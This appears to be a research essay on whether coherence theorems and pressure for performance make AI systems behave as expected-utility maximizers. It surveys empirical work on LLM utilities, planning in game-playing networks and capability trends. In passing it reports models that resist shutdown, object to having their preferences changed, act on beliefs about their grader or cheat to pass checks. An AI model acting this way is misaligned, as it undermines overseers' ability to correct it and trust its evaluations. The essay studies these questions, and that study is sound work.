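A model that never reasons about its grader could still have consistent preferences about other things. Many arguments about advanced AI assume an agent that maximizes expected utility, and the usual reason for expecting such agents is that agents with incoherent preferences do worse.

### The theorem and the money pump

By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent acts as if it maximized the expected value of some utility function $u$ if its preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms. These are completeness (it can compare any two lotteries), transitivity (its preferences don't form a cycle), continuity (its preferences don't reverse abruptly as probabilities change) and independence (mixing two lotteries with the same third one leaves their order unchanged). Levine notes that only the zero point and the unit of $u$ are arbitrary.

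Suppose a traveller likes Rome best, then Lisbon, then Vienna, and we assign Rome a utility of 1 and Vienna 0. Continuity ensures that some lottery between Rome and Vienna is as good as Lisbon for certain. If that lottery has a 70% chance of Rome, Lisbon's utility is 0.7. Independence lets us substitute this lottery for Lisbon anywhere, so a coin toss between Lisbon and Vienna is as good as a 35% chance of Rome and a 65% chance of Vienna. Its expected utility is 0.35.

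Nothing in the theorem concerns losing money or being outcompeted. That part of the case comes from a separate argument, the money pump. Suppose another traveller has circular preferences and would pay these prices to exchange tickets:

| Exchange | Price |
|---|---|
| Rome for Lisbon | €5 |
| Lisbon for Vienna | €5 |
| Vienna for Rome | €5 |

After three exchanges the traveller holds the Rome ticket again and is €15 poorer, and the dealer can start over.

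The general result has a one-line proof. Let $A(i,j)$ be the most an agent would pay to exchange $i$ for $j$, which is negative if the agent would have to be paid. A dealer can pump the agent if these prices add up to more than zero around some loop. So if an agent can't be pumped and would pay €5 for each of the first two exchanges in a loop of three, it must demand at least €10 for the third.

This argument proves that an agent with fixed prices must avoid certain cycles if a dealer is ready to exploit them, but not that the agent maximizes expected utility. Suppose a traveller wants €2 before exchanging one ticket for another, in either direction. No dealer can profit from this traveller, but no assignment of values to the tickets explains the prices. If Lisbon were worth €2 less than Rome, the traveller would want €2 to give up Rome for Lisbon but would pay €2 to change back.

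### What the preferences are about

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, points out that every policy maximizes some utility function if the function can depend on whole histories, including the agent's own actions. One such function assigns a utility of 1 to a history if every action in it is one the policy would have taken, and 0 otherwise. The policy then always gets the highest possible utility. A robot that twitches forever maximizes a utility function of this kind, and so does the traveller with circular preferences, who may value going round the loop.

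*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* restates Shah's argument that maximizing a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed, because every behaviour maximizes some utility function but not every behaviour is goal-directed. Its author accepts this reasoning but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also disagrees with Shah. She uses "goal-directed" to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. A system can be under pressure to become goal-directed even if no theorem implies that it must.

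Another reply is that training rarely rewards going in circles. If a developer scores an agent on where it ends up, gradient descent will tend to remove wasteful loops, so a preference for them is unlikely to survive. This is a good reason to expect preferences about outcomes, and Shah accepts that developers may well build goal-directed systems. But the reason comes from how developers train AI rather than from the axioms.

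Shah's construction is also limited as evidence about real networks because its utility functions can be very complex. A utility function over the sorting machine's three states needs three numbers. One over sequences of 20 actions with two choices each could need more than a million, and the construction sets them by copying the policy. Calling a system a utility maximizer is informative only if a fairly short utility function predicts choices that were not used to design or fit that function.

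### Preferences with gaps

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to a different part of the argument from exploitation, arguing that an agent can violate completeness without risking a sure loss.

A person can lack a strict preference between two options in two ways. If they are indifferent, as between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to one pot makes them choose it. But someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) observe that such cases are very common in ordinary life, and that standard decision theory treats the people who have them as irrational.

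A money pump can exploit gaps in an agent's preferences. Suppose the agent can keep the egg or give it up for a choice between the album and the egg minus a dollar. It has no preference between the egg and the album, so it may give up the egg. It also has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar, so it may then choose the egg minus a dollar. If it does, it ends up with the egg it started with and one dollar less.

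Thornley's remedy is a policy of never choosing an option strictly worse than one already turned down. After giving up the egg, the agent must take the album. He proves that this policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. If the policy forbids $X$ because $X$ is worse than the egg, and the only other option, $Y$, is worse than $X$, then by transitivity $Y$ is also worse than the egg. An agent that looked ahead would have seen that both options were worse and kept the egg.

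Some researchers reply that agents with gaps in their preferences will tend to make commitments that fill them. For example, an agent might refuse every exchange unless the new item is at least as good as the one it has. Suppose it holds the egg minus a dollar, and could exchange that for the album and then the album for the egg. It refuses the first exchange and misses a free dollar. Committing in advance to both exchanges would help. Thornley answers that planning ahead would also help, without filling any gap, because the loss comes from a short-sighted rule for making choices.

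A reader objected to the essay's title, arguing that the result about loops of prices is a theorem whose conclusion is a kind of coherence. Thornley answered that the result rules out cycles but doesn't imply expected utility maximization. The two then agreed on nearly all the mathematics. The complete class theorem, which does link avoiding dominated strategies to maximizing expected utility, assumes complete and transitive preferences. They also agreed that a case for AI risk needs a separate argument that AI systems will have goals.

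### How much protection coherence gives

Adam Bales, one of the philosophers who wrote about incomplete preferences, later asked whether advanced AI would avoid exploitation. He finds that even the mathematical part of the argument has a gap, because no money pump exploits violations of continuity. An agent might pay a penny to avoid any chance of some terrible outcome, whether the chance is one in ten or one in a trillion. That looks odd, but the agent gets something for its penny, so it isn't accepting a sure loss.

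He also doubts that being exploitable in this sense does much harm. Someone has to know about the agent's circular preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the right goods to offer. Such a person could also use fraud or better information, which work just as well on an expected-utility maximizer. Company boards show that successful organizations can function despite circular preferences. Suppose one director ranks three plans X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third Z, X, Y. Majorities then prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, yet boards go on deciding by majority vote.

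Full coherence also has drawbacks. Thirty yes-or-no facts allow over a billion possible states of the world, and calculating expected utilities across all of them may use computing power that would do more good elsewhere. An AI system with circular preferences might have reason not to build a coherent successor, because removing the cycle means dropping one of its own preferences.

Bales concludes that the pressures on AI development probably push systems towards *approximate* expected-utility maximization, especially in common situations or where exploitation is a real danger. This seems right, and it means researchers have to measure how coherent a system is.

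### Utilities fitted to language models' answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open and 5 proprietary language models on 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They sampled repeated answers with the options in both orders to estimate the probability that the model would choose each outcome.

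They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. To predict how often a model will choose outcome $x$ over outcome $y$, they divide the gap between the two means by the combined spread:

$$z=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The predicted chance is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the prediction is about 92%. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs but only 1,000 parameters to fit, so a good fit is far from guaranteed. Shah's construction over whole histories can't provide such a compact description.

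Larger models' answers fitted better, were more decisive, and were less often circular. If a model chose at random within every pair, a quarter of triples would form a cycle on average, since two of the eight possible patterns are circular. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

Besides checking for a consistent ranking, Mazeika and colleagues compared the utility of a lottery, fitted from the model's choices, with the average utility of its possible outcomes. The two were closer in more capable models, including when the model had to infer the probabilities, such as those of election results. In 20 small invented scenarios, the values that larger models gave to intermediate states more closely matched the chance that those states would lead to a good ending. This effect disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic.

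This evidence still consists mostly of answers to questions about preferences, which may not govern what a model does. The closest test of behaviour asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time, so the utilities are related to these answers, but answering such a question is still far from acting in the world.

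The question format also affects the results. If a model always picks the first option, averaging over both orders gives 50% for every pair, the same result as for an indifferent model. Larger models may therefore appear more decisive partly because the order of the options affects them less. Averaging over order also can't show whether the ranking would stay the same if the question were worded differently, for example by asking which outcome the model would help bring about.

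Forcing a choice between "A" and "B" also hides preferential gaps, because a model with no preference still has to pick a letter. Researchers could look for gaps by adding slightly improved versions of each outcome. A chooser with a gap would nearly always take the egg with a dollar over the egg alone, and the album with a dollar over the album alone, but would remain undecided between egg and album even when a dollar was added to either one. The Thurstonian model can't fit all those choices at once. Without such a test, a low rate of cycles is evidence for transitivity but little evidence for completeness.

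The fitted utilities were also troubling. Those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, although the model might deny this preference when asked directly. The researchers fitted a curve of the form $a\ln N+b$ to the value of $N$ lives in each country. If two countries share the same $a$, a ten-to-one exchange rate corresponds to a difference in $b$ of only $2.3a$. Small shifts in the answers can therefore change the exchange rate a lot, so the exact figure is less certain than the existence of a bias.

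As models became more capable and their preferences more coherent, they ranked outcomes that gave AI coercive power lower, though some capable models were exceptions. Their ranking of non-coercive power showed no trend. More capable models objected more strongly to outcomes in which their own preferences would be reversed, but Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't show that the models actively resist such changes.

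### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured consistency through mistakes. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into bias, the error of its average answer, and variance, the scatter of individual answers around that average. They call the share of the total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

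Suppose a question has two options, and the correct answer is the vector (1, 0). A model that is always wrong answers (0, 1), so its squared error is $1^2+1^2=2$. Its answer never varies, so all the error is bias. A model that is right half the time has an average squared error of 1. Its average answer is (0.5, 0.5), which has a squared error of 0.5, so 0.5 of the error is bias and the other 0.5 is variance.

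| Chooser | Error | Bias | Variance | Variance as share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Right half the time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Right nine times in ten | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

For a single question of this kind, a chooser that is right with probability $p$ has an error (squared bias plus variance) of $2(1-p)$ and a variance of $2p(1-p)$, so the variance share is $p$. The most accurate chooser in the table is therefore the most "incoherent" one, although its answers vary much less than those of the chooser that is right half the time. Over many questions, the measure divides total variance by total error, so it also depends on whether the mistakes are concentrated on a few questions.

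Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, on real software bugs, and on questions about AI safety. Their main measure uses logarithms of probabilities, but squared error gave similar results. More of the error came from variance on questions where models reasoned for longer and on coding tasks where they took more actions. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it answered differently in nearly every sample, so any single answer about shutdown is poor evidence of a settled preference.

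Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts had a much higher variance share, with nearly the same accuracy. But the researchers did not assign those lengths, and an attempt that goes wrong may both run longer and produce a less predictable answer. Length would then be a result of the attempt going wrong. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, the variance share fell slightly for every model but Sonnet 4, which fits that explanation better than the idea that thinking longer makes a model erratic.

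Averaging several attempts also helped, since it divides the variance by the number of attempts and leaves the bias unchanged. For the chooser that is right half the time, averaging ten answers would cut the variance from 0.5 to 0.05 and variance's share of the error from 50% to 9%. An agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file can't average over attempts.

Larger Qwen3 models had a smaller share of their error due to variance on easy questions. On the hardest questions that share stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. Some of the rise may reflect improving accuracy. If a model goes from being right 30% of the time to 50% on a two-option question, its bias falls from 0.98 to 0.5 while its variance rises only from 0.42 to 0.5, so the variance share goes from 30% to 50%. On easy questions, a larger model's few remaining errors may include some where the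 answer key is wrong. The measure makes no allowance for this, so it would count a model that consistently gave the correct answer to such a question as biased.

Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers interpret this as learning the right objective sooner than learning to pursue it reliably over many steps.

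### Whether variable errors mean incoherent goals

Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This follows only if inconsistent mistakes are evidence against consistent goals, and often they aren't. A weak chess player wants to win every game but blunders differently in each. In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy against a skilled opponent is to choose at random, even though the goal is always to win. Consistent mistakes don't show that a system has a goal either, since a lookup table with one wrong entry has no goal and makes the same mistake every time.

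The measure also averages over repeated attempts at one task, but a goal shows up across different tasks. The late copy of o3 usually broke or kept its promise depending on what it believed about its grader, so it would look inconsistent to anyone who pooled the results.

Hägele and colleagues concede part of this. Their tasks have correct answers, and they think the models' training objectives for such tasks were close to what the developers intended. They divide bias into two gaps, one between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and one between that objective and what the developers wanted. More capable models might shrink the variance and the first gap, but if the objective itself was wrong, the remaining error would be consistent. The paper's results are therefore weak evidence about the case that worries people most, in which a model competently pursues a badly chosen objective.

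They are better evidence about the chance of completing a long plan. If each of 500 steps carried an independent 1% risk of a fatal error, a model would finish fewer than one plan in a hundred. To finish half of them, it would have to keep the risk below about 0.14% per step or catch its mistakes. Levine reports that by May 2026 the best models completed half of a set of software tasks that take skilled people about sixteen hours, so on such tasks they must be doing one or the other. Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, and the split between bias and variance could differ in newer ones.

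### Training a model to be coherent

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families act on their own stated beliefs. In one example, a college can offer a student extra support. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000. If the chance of dropping out is $p$, the expected cost is $100(1-p)$ for support and $1{,}000p$ for doing nothing, so support is better when $p$ is above about 9%. A model that puts the risk at 30% but recommends doing nothing contradicts itself, whether or not 30% is accurate.

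The researchers built 200 such cases from 20 datasets in areas such as medicine, finance and education. They asked for a probability before mentioning any costs, then posed the decision with five pairs of costs, described in eight ways, including as insurance, betting and trading. When the models answered without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability given in the same answer. The models also changed their probabilities once the costs were mentioned, though the evidence about the student was the same.

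Yamin and colleagues then trained each model on worked answers that combined the model's original probability with the action that minimized expected cost. They kept five of the 20 subject areas and some of the descriptions out of training.

The decision rule transferred well to new subjects. Of the six models trained to answer directly, five had error rates on unseen subjects within 3 percentage points of their rates on familiar ones, and the sixth had a lower rate on unseen subjects. The rule transferred less well to new descriptions. When training had left out a whole class of descriptions, such as both betting and trading, these models still misapplied the costs in 16% to 43% of decisions. Training on written reasoning worked better in most cases, and brought errors on familiar descriptions below 2% for three models. But on unfamiliar classes of description, three of the six did worse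 than they had before training, when they were only asked to reason step by step.

Keeping the probability steady showed the opposite pattern. New descriptions hardly changed how much it drifted, while new subjects doubled or tripled the drift. So one part of coherent choice that a model learns can carry over to new subjects even when another part doesn't.

Yamin and colleagues found that small models treated mathematically equivalent descriptions differently, which adds to the worry about wording in Mazeika and colleagues' survey. This doesn't refute the survey's fitted utilities, because larger models may be more consistent and the survey set a different task, such as choosing between a parrot and a change in property law. But it is a reason to repeat the survey with several wordings before treating its utilities as a fixed property of a model.

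In another test, the researchers replaced one or both costs with irrelevant text of the same length. The right response was to name what was missing and make no decision. Without training or written reasoning, the models recognized which costs were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases. After training to answer directly, one model recognized this in 85% of cases and the others in at least 93%.

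Yamin and colleagues' models became more coherent because the researchers trained them for coherence, so the experiment isn't evidence that coherence arises by itself. The utilities also came from the prompt. If the prompt reversed the two costs, a well-trained model would often reverse its decision, and it would be equally coherent both times. Developers can apparently train a system to maximize expected utility without giving it a lasting utility function of its own, whereas the classical arguments about advanced AI assume that the agent already has one.

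## Whether greater capability brings systems closer to the ideal

Yamin and colleagues' models became more coherent because researchers trained them for it. According to a long-standing argument, systems will become more coherent even without such training. Developers want systems that perform well, and departures from the best choice reduce performance, so those departures should shrink as systems improve. If so, theorems about ideal agents may be a fair guide to future systems even if they describe today's networks badly.

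### The argument from pressure for performance

An early version of this argument concerned systems that rewrite themselves. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) argues that self-improvement makes systems converge on the rational agent of John von Neumann's economics. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) adds that such systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions and try to act as rational economic agents, unless something counteracts this tendency.

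Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, extended the argument to pressure from outside the system. His example, in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, starts from two choices many people make. They prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with only a 10% chance of getting to play, so no utility function over the prizes fits both choices.

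Suppose someone with these preferences faces the second pair of gambles, with a switch set to the $1 million gamble. They pay a cent to move it to the $5 million one. A die roll then determines whether they get to play. If they do, they now prefer the certain million, so they pay another cent to move the switch back to where it started.

Almost any kind of optimization would tend to remove such a loss, even if nobody is aiming for coherence. The agent or its programmers might notice the waste and correct it, or reinforcement learning might favour behaviour that keeps the money. Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence takes too much computation for any real agent. But if people can predict a large and damaging violation in advance, a powerful agent should be able to find and fix it. The argument requires strong, general optimization, and Yudkowsky has given a 75% probability that an agent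 powerful enough to threaten humanity will have undergone it.

Turner once defended his power-seeking theorems with a similar argument. If people can see that staying on serves most goals better than being shut down, a more intelligent agent should see it too. Likewise, someone who can't predict how Garry Kasparov will open a chess game can still predict that he won't let a beginner checkmate him in two moves.

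### Regret that vanishes in the limit

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, makes a related argument from regret bounds in a comment on Steven Byrnes's essay *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*. Kosoy claims that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have Bayesian regret that vanishes in the limit. Bayesian regret measures how much worse a learner does than an agent that knew the true environment from the start, averaged over many possible environments. Kosoy thinks deep reinforcement learning also satisfies such a bound, though nobody yet knows how to weight the environments or how fast the regret shrinks.

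The claim that greater capability brings systems closer to the ideal is partly a matter of definition. Kosoy proposes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact, so a system that never approached optimal behaviour wouldn't count as having learned. Kosoy also points to humans, who can write code and design rockets even though evolution selected them for gathering berries and running away from lions. This suggests that the way humans learn comes with some general guarantee.

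Kosoy also explains where such guarantees fail. Suppose an agent can choose between actions A and B only once. One leads permanently to a state that gives a reward at every step, the other to a state that never gives any, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Whatever it does, there is a possible environment in which its regret grows forever, and being more intelligent doesn't help. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that most algorithms with regret guarantees essentially try every behaviour, which is a problem when some errors are permanent. Their agent avoids this by asking a mentor for help and applying what it learns to similar states.

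Even when every mistake is reversible, a learner can take a very long time to approach optimal performance. Kosoy describes a game in which the agent must enter a password one binary digit at a time and finds out only at the end whether it was right. A 20-digit password has about a million possibilities, and a 40-digit password has about a trillion. The game is easy to describe, and an agent that knew the password would win immediately, but any learner has to guess.

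The usual proofs also assume that the learner's hypotheses include the true environment. The real world is too complicated for this to hold, partly because it contains the computer running the learner. Byrnes also doubts that future AI will be close enough to Bayesian for this kind of analysis, since common methods such as deep Q-learning don't look Bayesian at all.

Permanent shutdown is irreversible, so regret bounds give little reason to expect optimal behaviour in the very choice that the power-seeking theorems emphasize.

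### Departures that cost little or nothing

Selection can only remove a departure from the ideal if it lowers the training score. In Yudkowsky's example, the gambler always loses one cent and loses a second cent 10% of the time, for an average loss of 1.1 cents. Leaving the switch alone is worth $100,000 on average, so the loss is about one part in nine million. Random variation would hide a difference that small from almost any training process. If nobody offers to move the switch, the gambler loses nothing, so selection can't remove the departure.

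Arbital lists loopholes of this kind, noting that some violations may be too harmless to be worth removing and that some kinds of pressure may produce a very capable agent without removing a particular flaw. Yudkowsky expects harmless violations to stay harmless because nobody could exploit them. That is true of violations that would be harmless in every situation, but a flaw that is harmless throughout training can be harmful later if training never included the situation where it matters.

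Under the tabular policy gradient formula, a choice that arises in one episode in a thousand takes a thousand times as long to learn as one that arises in every episode, other things being equal. In a network, however, behavior in rare situations depends mostly on what the network has learned from common ones. More pressure for a high score also doesn't favor one policy over another when both score equally.

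A rising score is also not enough to infer a system's objective. Later copies of o3 were more responsive to their beliefs about the grader than earlier ones, but a better score could equally come from a larger stock of narrow habits. A critic of Turner's theorems argued that the best arrangement of neurons for human reproduction would probably include vast knowledge from birth, which doesn't help predict what people do. Conversely, people know almost nothing about optimal play in the video game StarCraft, yet they can be confident that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, won't take over the world.

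### The best program for a limited machine

Computation also costs time, and Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, build this into the definition of the ideal. A perfectly rational agent is the best of all possible rules $f$ for turning observations into actions. A bounded-optimal agent is the best program $l$ among the set $\mathcal{L}_M$ that a particular machine $M$ can run:

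$$f_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{f}\,V(f,\mathbf{E})\qquad\qquad l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$$

$V$ is the expected value achieved across a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$. In tournament chess, a program that searched every game to its end would find the perfect move, but it would run out of time long before playing it. The perfectly rational rule exists mathematically, but no program on an ordinary computer implements it.

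Their simplest case is a machine that must act before a deadline and can choose among three procedures. A procedure's quality is the reward for acting on its answer, and the machine gets no reward if it has no answer in time.

| Procedure | Quality | Run time | Value with a 6-second deadline | Value if the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2 seconds | 0.2 | 0.16 |
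| B | 0.5 | 5 seconds | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.7 | 7 seconds | 0 | 0.21 |

C makes the best decisions but is worthless with a six-second deadline because it can't finish in time. Russell and Subramanian prove that with a known deadline, the best program is the highest-quality single procedure that finishes in time, which here is B. If B is a rule of thumb that always errs in the same direction, the bounded-optimal machine will keep making that error. Developers who kept searching for better programs on the same machine would converge on B rather than C.

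If the machine were 20% faster, C would finish in about 5.8 seconds and become the best choice. So the claim that greater capability brings systems closer to the ideal is more plausible when the gains come from extra computing power than when they come from better use of a fixed amount. Yudkowsky thinks it plausible that powerful agents will strictly follow some bounded form of coherence, but he admits that nobody knows what it would look like.

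### What longer tasks add

Developers increasingly train systems on long and varied tasks, which answers some of these objections. Suppose an awkward situation has a 0.1% chance of arising in each hour of work, and mishandling it ruins the whole task. A policy that always mishandles it but is otherwise perfect fails 0.1% of one-hour tasks and about 9.5% of hundred-hour tasks, since $1-0.999^{100} \approx 0.095$. The flaw barely affects selection when tasks are short, but becomes one of the main causes of failure when they are long.

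Varied training can also separate policies that would otherwise earn the same reward, as moving the coin did in CoinRun. A system that meets a new problem in every episode can't rely on memorized responses, so training should reward general methods such as planning.

The same reasoning applies to shutdown only if interruptions occur during training, and the result then depends on how developers score them. If an interrupted task counts as a failure, training rewards avoiding interruption, and longer tasks provide more opportunities to learn how. That incentive disappears if developers leave interrupted episodes out of the score. It reverses if they give credit for stopping when told to. More capable training methods would make the system better at whichever behaviour the scoring favours.

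### Networks that learned to look ahead

Researchers have found direct evidence that networks can learn to plan without being designed to. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero's network without its usual search. The network is still a very strong player without it. From 900,000 puzzles, they selected about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker version didn't.

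The network stores a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. The researchers ran it on a puzzle and on a slightly altered copy in which the original solution no longer worked well. Then they copied the numbers for one square from the altered run into the original run. If the network looks ahead, the square where the player's next move will land should affect its choice of the current move.

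On average, overwriting that square had an effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. Overwriting the most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the destination of the present move, would have cut it only to about 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often carries information from the future square back to the present move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in it to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 numbers to zero had much less effect. A simple statistical model could predict the player's next move from the network with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy.

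The puzzles were unusually likely to need look-ahead, so these figures don't describe the network's play in general. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, but that this behavior depends heavily on the position.

Chess programs learn from the results of a search, which might encourage a network to imitate one. That explanation doesn't cover the agent that Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, because it was trained to play Sokoban without any explicit model of the game. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. The team trained simple classifiers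 to read from the agent's network where it would walk and which way it would push each box. The decoded routes usually connected boxes to targets. The network extended them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked.

To test whether these plans controlled behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers then added to the network patterns that represented "never go here" along the short route and a first step along the long one.

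| What the plan concerned | Took the long route with the plan patterns | Took it with random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90% to 99% | 28% to 34% |
| A box's path | 56% to 81% | 4% to 32% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. During the first part of training, the plans became readable at about the same time as the agent began to solve more levels when given extra time to think.

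Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how a similar network stores its plans. Erasing what 59 plan-carrying parts of the network had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 parts. The agent had trained on 10 by 10 boards. It solved a 40 by 40 level only after the researchers made the connections that extend a plan 1.4 times as strong, because it couldn't otherwise keep such long paths stable.

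These experiments support the claim that training can produce planning when a task demands it. Turner restricts his argument about reward to model-free methods, and the experiments complicate that restriction because a model-free method can produce an agent that plans internally. But the Sokoban agent plans routes for boxes, and nothing in these results suggests that it plans for reward. Its planning also worked best at the scale it was trained on.

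### Right answers that the network discards

Even if a network can plan, its plans may not determine its action. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the output stage of Leela's network to each of its 15 layers to see which move it would have played had it stopped there. They collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which an intermediate layer yielded the winning move but the final layer yielded a different one.

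The look-ahead was working normally in these positions. But 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network played a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the solutions ended in checkmate, and about half of those were mates in two. From Turner's reasoning about Kasparov, we would expect a strong player to see these.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the later layers had learned a general preference for safe play. To test this, they changed the network's activity to make it give less weight to the opponent's threats. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. The same change recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

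The failures could also have come from a faulty training objective, so the researchers reran the search that generates Leela's training targets. On average, 93% of the search's visits went to the correct move, so training on these positions would have taught the network the right answer, but such positions most likely never came up in training. The network apparently learned from ordinary games that caution helps, and applied this to positions where caution was a mistake.

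The final layer makes the network much stronger overall. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the full network rated about 600 points higher than the version that stopped one layer earlier. By the usual formula for chess ratings, the earlier version would score only about 3% against it. A change can therefore greatly improve average play and still worsen play in some rare positions, as critics of the argument from performance would expect.

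With enough search, the full Leela engine solves the forgotten puzzles, so Turner's reasoning holds up better for the engine than for the network alone. Extra computation brings Leela closer to optimal play here, although it didn't fix the failures of Zhou and Riis's program in Nim.

### Longer time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By May 2026 it was sixteen hours, the length of the software tasks that Levine mentions.

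In a simple model, a system has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of work. With a horizon of $h$ hours, it completes a task of $t$ hours with probability $2^{-t/h}$. Lengthening the horizon from one hour to 16 cuts the failure rate on one-hour tasks from 50% to about 4%. Each doubling of the horizon roughly halves the failure rate on short tasks, so these systems are quickly approaching a perfect score on tasks of any fixed length.

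At any given moment, though, systems are much less reliable on long tasks. In the same model, a system with a 16-hour horizon is 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes. To be 99% reliable on 16-hour tasks, it would need a horizon about 69 times as long, or about six more doublings. Even a perfect score shows only that the work passes the check, and many tasks accept a solution that is far from the best one. A system can also sometimes pass by cheating.

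### Where the predictions differ

Both sides expect average performance to keep improving. They disagree about what happens elsewhere.

| Observation | If pressure for performance is enough | If the critics are right |
|---|---|---|
| Rare situations, as average scores rise | Errors fall at a similar rate | Errors fall more slowly, and sometimes rise |
| A known flaw that would be cheap to fix | It disappears as models improve | It lasts until developers train against it |
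| Separately trained systems facing a new choice | They increasingly agree on the best option | They keep following the habits of their training |
| Choices about shutdown | Resistance grows with capability for most goals | Resistance depends on how training treated interruptions |

On the first two, the evidence from games favours the critics. Leela's final layer made it a much stronger player but discarded some checkmates that earlier layers had found, and KataGo remained vulnerable to new versions of the ring attack after training against the old ones. Both systems have a fixed design, and a much more capable system that studied its own games might do better.

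The evidence on coherence is more favourable to the argument from performance. In Mazeika and colleagues' survey, larger models expressed fewer circular preferences, although nobody had deliberately trained them for consistency. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* nevertheless predicts that deep learning is unlikely to produce agents that consistently maximize a utility function, and notes that no animal does so. Models could also keep becoming more consistent without becoming optimal for their training reward.

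Researchers could test the prediction about shutdown by training two series of increasingly capable agents on the same tasks, penalizing one for interruptions and rewarding the other for accepting them. If capability itself drives resistance to shutdown, resistance in new situations should rise with capability in both series. If the critics are right, the difference in resistance between the two should grow as the agents become more capable.
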